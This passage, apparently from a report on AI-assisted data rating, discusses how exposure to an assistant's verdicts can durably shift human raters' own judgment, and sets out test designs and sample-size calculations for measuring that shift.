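Another precaution is to hide the assistant's verdict until raters have recorded their own. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which this reduced over-reliance. That result concerns people's decisions after seeing the advice.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer seems less effective against lasting effects. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people gave their own answer to every array before they saw the AI's, and those first answers still drifted towards the AI's bias. In the 2023 experiment with the order reversed, completing 40 samples alone before getting the AI didn't help either. Judging first keeps the AI's verdict on an item from influencing the rater's first answer to it, but the rater sees the verdict afterwards and can learn from it.

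People may also learn little useful from AI advice they see after making their own decision. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) on judging the nutrients in meals. People who decided first, then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation, learned no more than people who were told only whether they had been right. People did learn when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation. This fits the finding that raters benefited from an assistant that showed evidence without a verdict, although that study measured their accuracy only while they had the evidence.

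When raters judge each item before seeing the assistant's answer, they spend as much time as they would on a full unaided judgment, so the assistant no longer saves any work. But the team gets a continuous record of each rater's first answers, which might show a drift. Practice and changes in the material also alter people's answers, so the team would need to compare the record with first answers from raters who never see the assistant.

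### Training people to check

Telling raters to check the assistant's work may do less than letting them see it fail. According to Trattner, a 2008 experiment by Bahner and others found that people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. The experiment tested how much people checked while they were using the aid.

Trattner's own paper is a theory of what people retain from such checks. It concerns people who practise judging whether evidence supports a claim. An AI offers them verdicts, and a correct explanation from another source follows each one. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial with trained athletes. A person asked whether the evidence is sufficient can copy the AI's verdict. But if they are asked which change to the trial would make it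 sufficient, they have to notice that the trial tested the wrong people, because the verdict doesn't contain the answer. Trattner calls the second kind of task "check-requiring".

The theory's central assumption is that people learn the same amount from each check, whatever prompted it. If people can copy an assistant's verdicts, they should therefore learn more from an assistant known to make errors than from a perfect one, because doubt makes them check. If the task already forces them to check, doubt should make no difference to how much they learn.

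A task might require raters who have a reference checker to copy out the sentence in the source that supports the claim. The checker's tick doesn't supply that sentence, so they have to look for it themselves, and they can't find it if the source doesn't exist.

Trattner has not tested the theory on people. In 1,000 simulations with different settings, practice that required checking raised unaided accuracy 90 days later by a median of 5.8 points, compared with practice that let people copy an assistant that was always right. The gain ranged from 1.3 to 13.9 points in the middle 80% of simulations. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not evidence that the training works. The theory covers only practice followed by correct explanations. Trattner explicitly leaves out everyday oversight, where an assistant's errors may go unnoticed, and what happens to skills people already have.

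One simulation compared learning with mere caution, in which people become less willing to accept any claim. Caution raised accuracy by 4.3 points on claims that people should have rejected or left undecided, but lowered it by 9.8 points on claims they should have accepted. A trainer who tested raters only on answers with invented sources would mistake such caution for skill. This kind of training would also require someone to write suitable tasks and explanations, and raters would spend longer on each item.

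### Breaks and varied assistants

A break between assisted and unaided work might let a shift fade before it affects any labels. The tissue-sample experiments included no break, so they didn't test this. Research on anchoring suggests that a weekend may be too short, since the influence of random prices was still measurable after eight weeks.

A break probably won't help raters who have come to believe the assistant's standard is right, because being away gives them no reason to change their minds. Breaks are also expensive unless raters can do unrelated work in the meantime.

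Using several assistants might prevent raters from learning any one assistant's mistakes. In Glickman and Sharot's dot task, an algorithm that erred in both directions did not bias people's own later estimates in either direction, but this was a single noisy algorithm, not several assistants with different biases. Language models share many of their mistakes, so the errors of a mixture of them would probably be less balanced than that algorithm's.

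Teams could assign each rater one assistant or rotate raters among several. Suppose one of four assistants misses invented sources. With fixed assignments, only a quarter of the raters see its wrong approvals. Rotation exposes all the raters, but each sees a quarter as many. The total exposure is the same, but fixed assignments leave three quarters of the raters unaffected by this error, so a majority vote will usually correct it. Rotation would be better only if people ignore a mistake they see rarely, which is plausible but unproven. Either way, the team has to pay for several assistants, some of which will be less accurate than the best one.

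### Raters who never have the assistant

A team can also keep some raters unassisted from the start. The assistant won't have influenced their labels, and the team can compare the other raters with them, but this doesn't protect the raters who use the assistant.

If some raters work without the assistant, the loss in accuracy depends on how much the assistant helps. In the second wave of the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, evidence raised raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences by 6 points. If a tenth of a team worked without that help, the team's average accuracy on such sentences would fall by 0.6 points. By the third wave, evidence no longer made a significant difference, so the loss would have been close to zero.

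Because raters improve with practice, the comparison group has to work at the same time as the others. Within each round of their study, Jain and colleagues launched all the groups at once.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show how such a group fits into a larger design. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they get used to it. They define four effects at a given time, which for raters would be:

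- The global effect is the difference between raters who have had the assistant all along and raters who have never had it.
- The immediate effect is the difference between raters who are getting the assistant for the first time and raters who have never had it.
- The habituation effect is the difference between raters who have had the assistant all along and raters who are getting it for the first time.
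- The skilling effect is the difference between raters who have just lost the assistant and raters who have never had it.

The skilling effect is the lasting effect on unaided judgment, measured as soon as the help ends. The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, so it can hide a gradual decline. If an assistant cuts errors by 10 points on the first day and growing carelessness then adds 8, a comparison at the end still shows a 2-point reduction in errors.

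Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four by giving some people the assistant throughout, some never, and the rest for periods that start or stop at different times. If some raters lost the assistant after one week, others after two and others after four, the team could also see whether the shift grows with exposure.

Many trials instead switch the assistance on or off at random for each case. This gives a biased estimate if earlier advice affects later decisions, because the "unaided" decisions then come from people who have already used the assistant. Wang and Baiocchi's method also assumes that one person's decisions don't depend on whether a colleague has the assistant. Raters who discuss difficult items would violate that assumption, so the two groups should have separate discussion channels.

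### A test for a rater team

Vicente and colleagues used the essential parts of such a test with their medical students, who worked either with the AI or without it before everyone classified new samples alone. A rater team could do the same with its own material and add a test at the start. For the reference checker that misses invented sources, the steps would be:

1. Prepare two sets of test items of similar difficulty. Each has 20 answers that cite an invented source and 20 that cite a real source that looks equally doubtful.
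2. Have every rater judge one set without the assistant and without learning the answers. Half the raters start with the first set and half with the second.
3. Assign raters at random to work with the assistant or without it, on the same kind of items, for about four weeks.
4. Switch the assistant off and have everyone judge the other set.
5. Calculate how much each group's error rate changed, and subtract one change from the other.

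In symbols:

lasting effect = (after − before, assisted raters) − (after − before, never-assisted raters)

Here is an invented example:

| Invented sources missed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted raters | 8% | 10% | +2 points |
| Never-assisted raters | 8% | 5% | −3 points |

The lasting effect is 2 − (−3), or 5 points. A manager who looked only at the assisted raters would see a 2-point rise and might dismiss it as chance. The other 3 points are the improvement these raters would have made without the assistant.

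The answers with real sources help show whether evaluators have become more willing to approve answers or less skilled at judging them. For the same reason, the test should include some items with faults the assistant catches well, such as misquotations.

A second test two or more weeks later would show whether the effect fades. It requires a third set of items, and both groups must work without the assistant in the meantime. The team should try to prevent secret use of chatbots. It should also record who drops out, because raters who dislike working without the assistant may leave before the last test.

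When a question has no known answer, such as which of two replies is more tactful, the team can compare how often each group chooses the reply the assistant would choose. If the assisted raters' unaided choices have moved towards the assistant's and the other raters' haven't, the assistant has changed their judgment, though the test can't show whether the change is for the worse.

### How many raters the test needs

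Suppose the team wants to distinguish an error rate of 10% among assisted raters from 5% among never-assisted raters in the final test. If all judgments were independent, the number needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.10 and 0.05, n is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 judgments.

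Judgments by the same rater aren't independent, so the required number of judgments must be multiplied by the design effect. With 20 items per rater and a correlation of 0.1 between two judgments by the same person, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Each group then needs about 430 × 2.9, or roughly 1,250 judgments, which takes 63 raters.

Giving each rater more items only slightly reduces the number of raters needed. The team would still need about 53 raters per group with 40 critical items each, and about 47 with 100. Even with unlimited items, it would need at least about 43.

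The number of raters needed depends much more on the size of the shift. Twenty raters per group would be enough to tell 15% from 5%, but telling 7% from 5% would take about 320 per group. An effect as large as the one among the medical students, whose error rate was 25 percentage points higher after using the AI, would be obvious even in a small team.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and it may be too low. In Vicente and Matute's Experiment 3, people's unaided error rates varied much more than they would if each person's answers were independent, and the published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.46 in all three groups. At that correlation, the team would need about 210 raters per group instead of 63. Answers with invented sources differ more from each other than the experiment's samples, which were all of one kind, and this should make the correlation lower. The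 team should still estimate it from the first test before deciding how many raters to use.

These figures apply to a comparison of final scores. Comparing the two groups' changes multiplies the number of raters by about 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between raters' scores on the first and second tests. Subtracting the first score removes stable differences between raters but adds the random error of another test. If r is below 0.5, the random error outweighs the benefit. A standard alternative is to compare final scores after adjusting them statistically for the first ones, which multiplies the number by about 1 − r² and so never makes it larger:

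| Correlation between tests (r) | Raters per group, comparing changes | Raters per group, adjusting for the first test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 101 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 47 |
| 0.7 | 38 | 32 |

The cost is moderate for a large developer and high for a small team. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters judged about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, 126 raters who each judged 40 items twice would need about 400 paid hours, plus the time to write the items.

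A test of this size can miss a small shift. If both groups of 63 raters ended with an error rate of 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +3 percentage points. Showing that an effect is negligible takes many more people than detecting a large one. Trattner calculates that his own proposed experiment would need about 530 people per condition to show that a difference is smaller than 2 points, and about 2,100 to show that it is smaller than 1 point.
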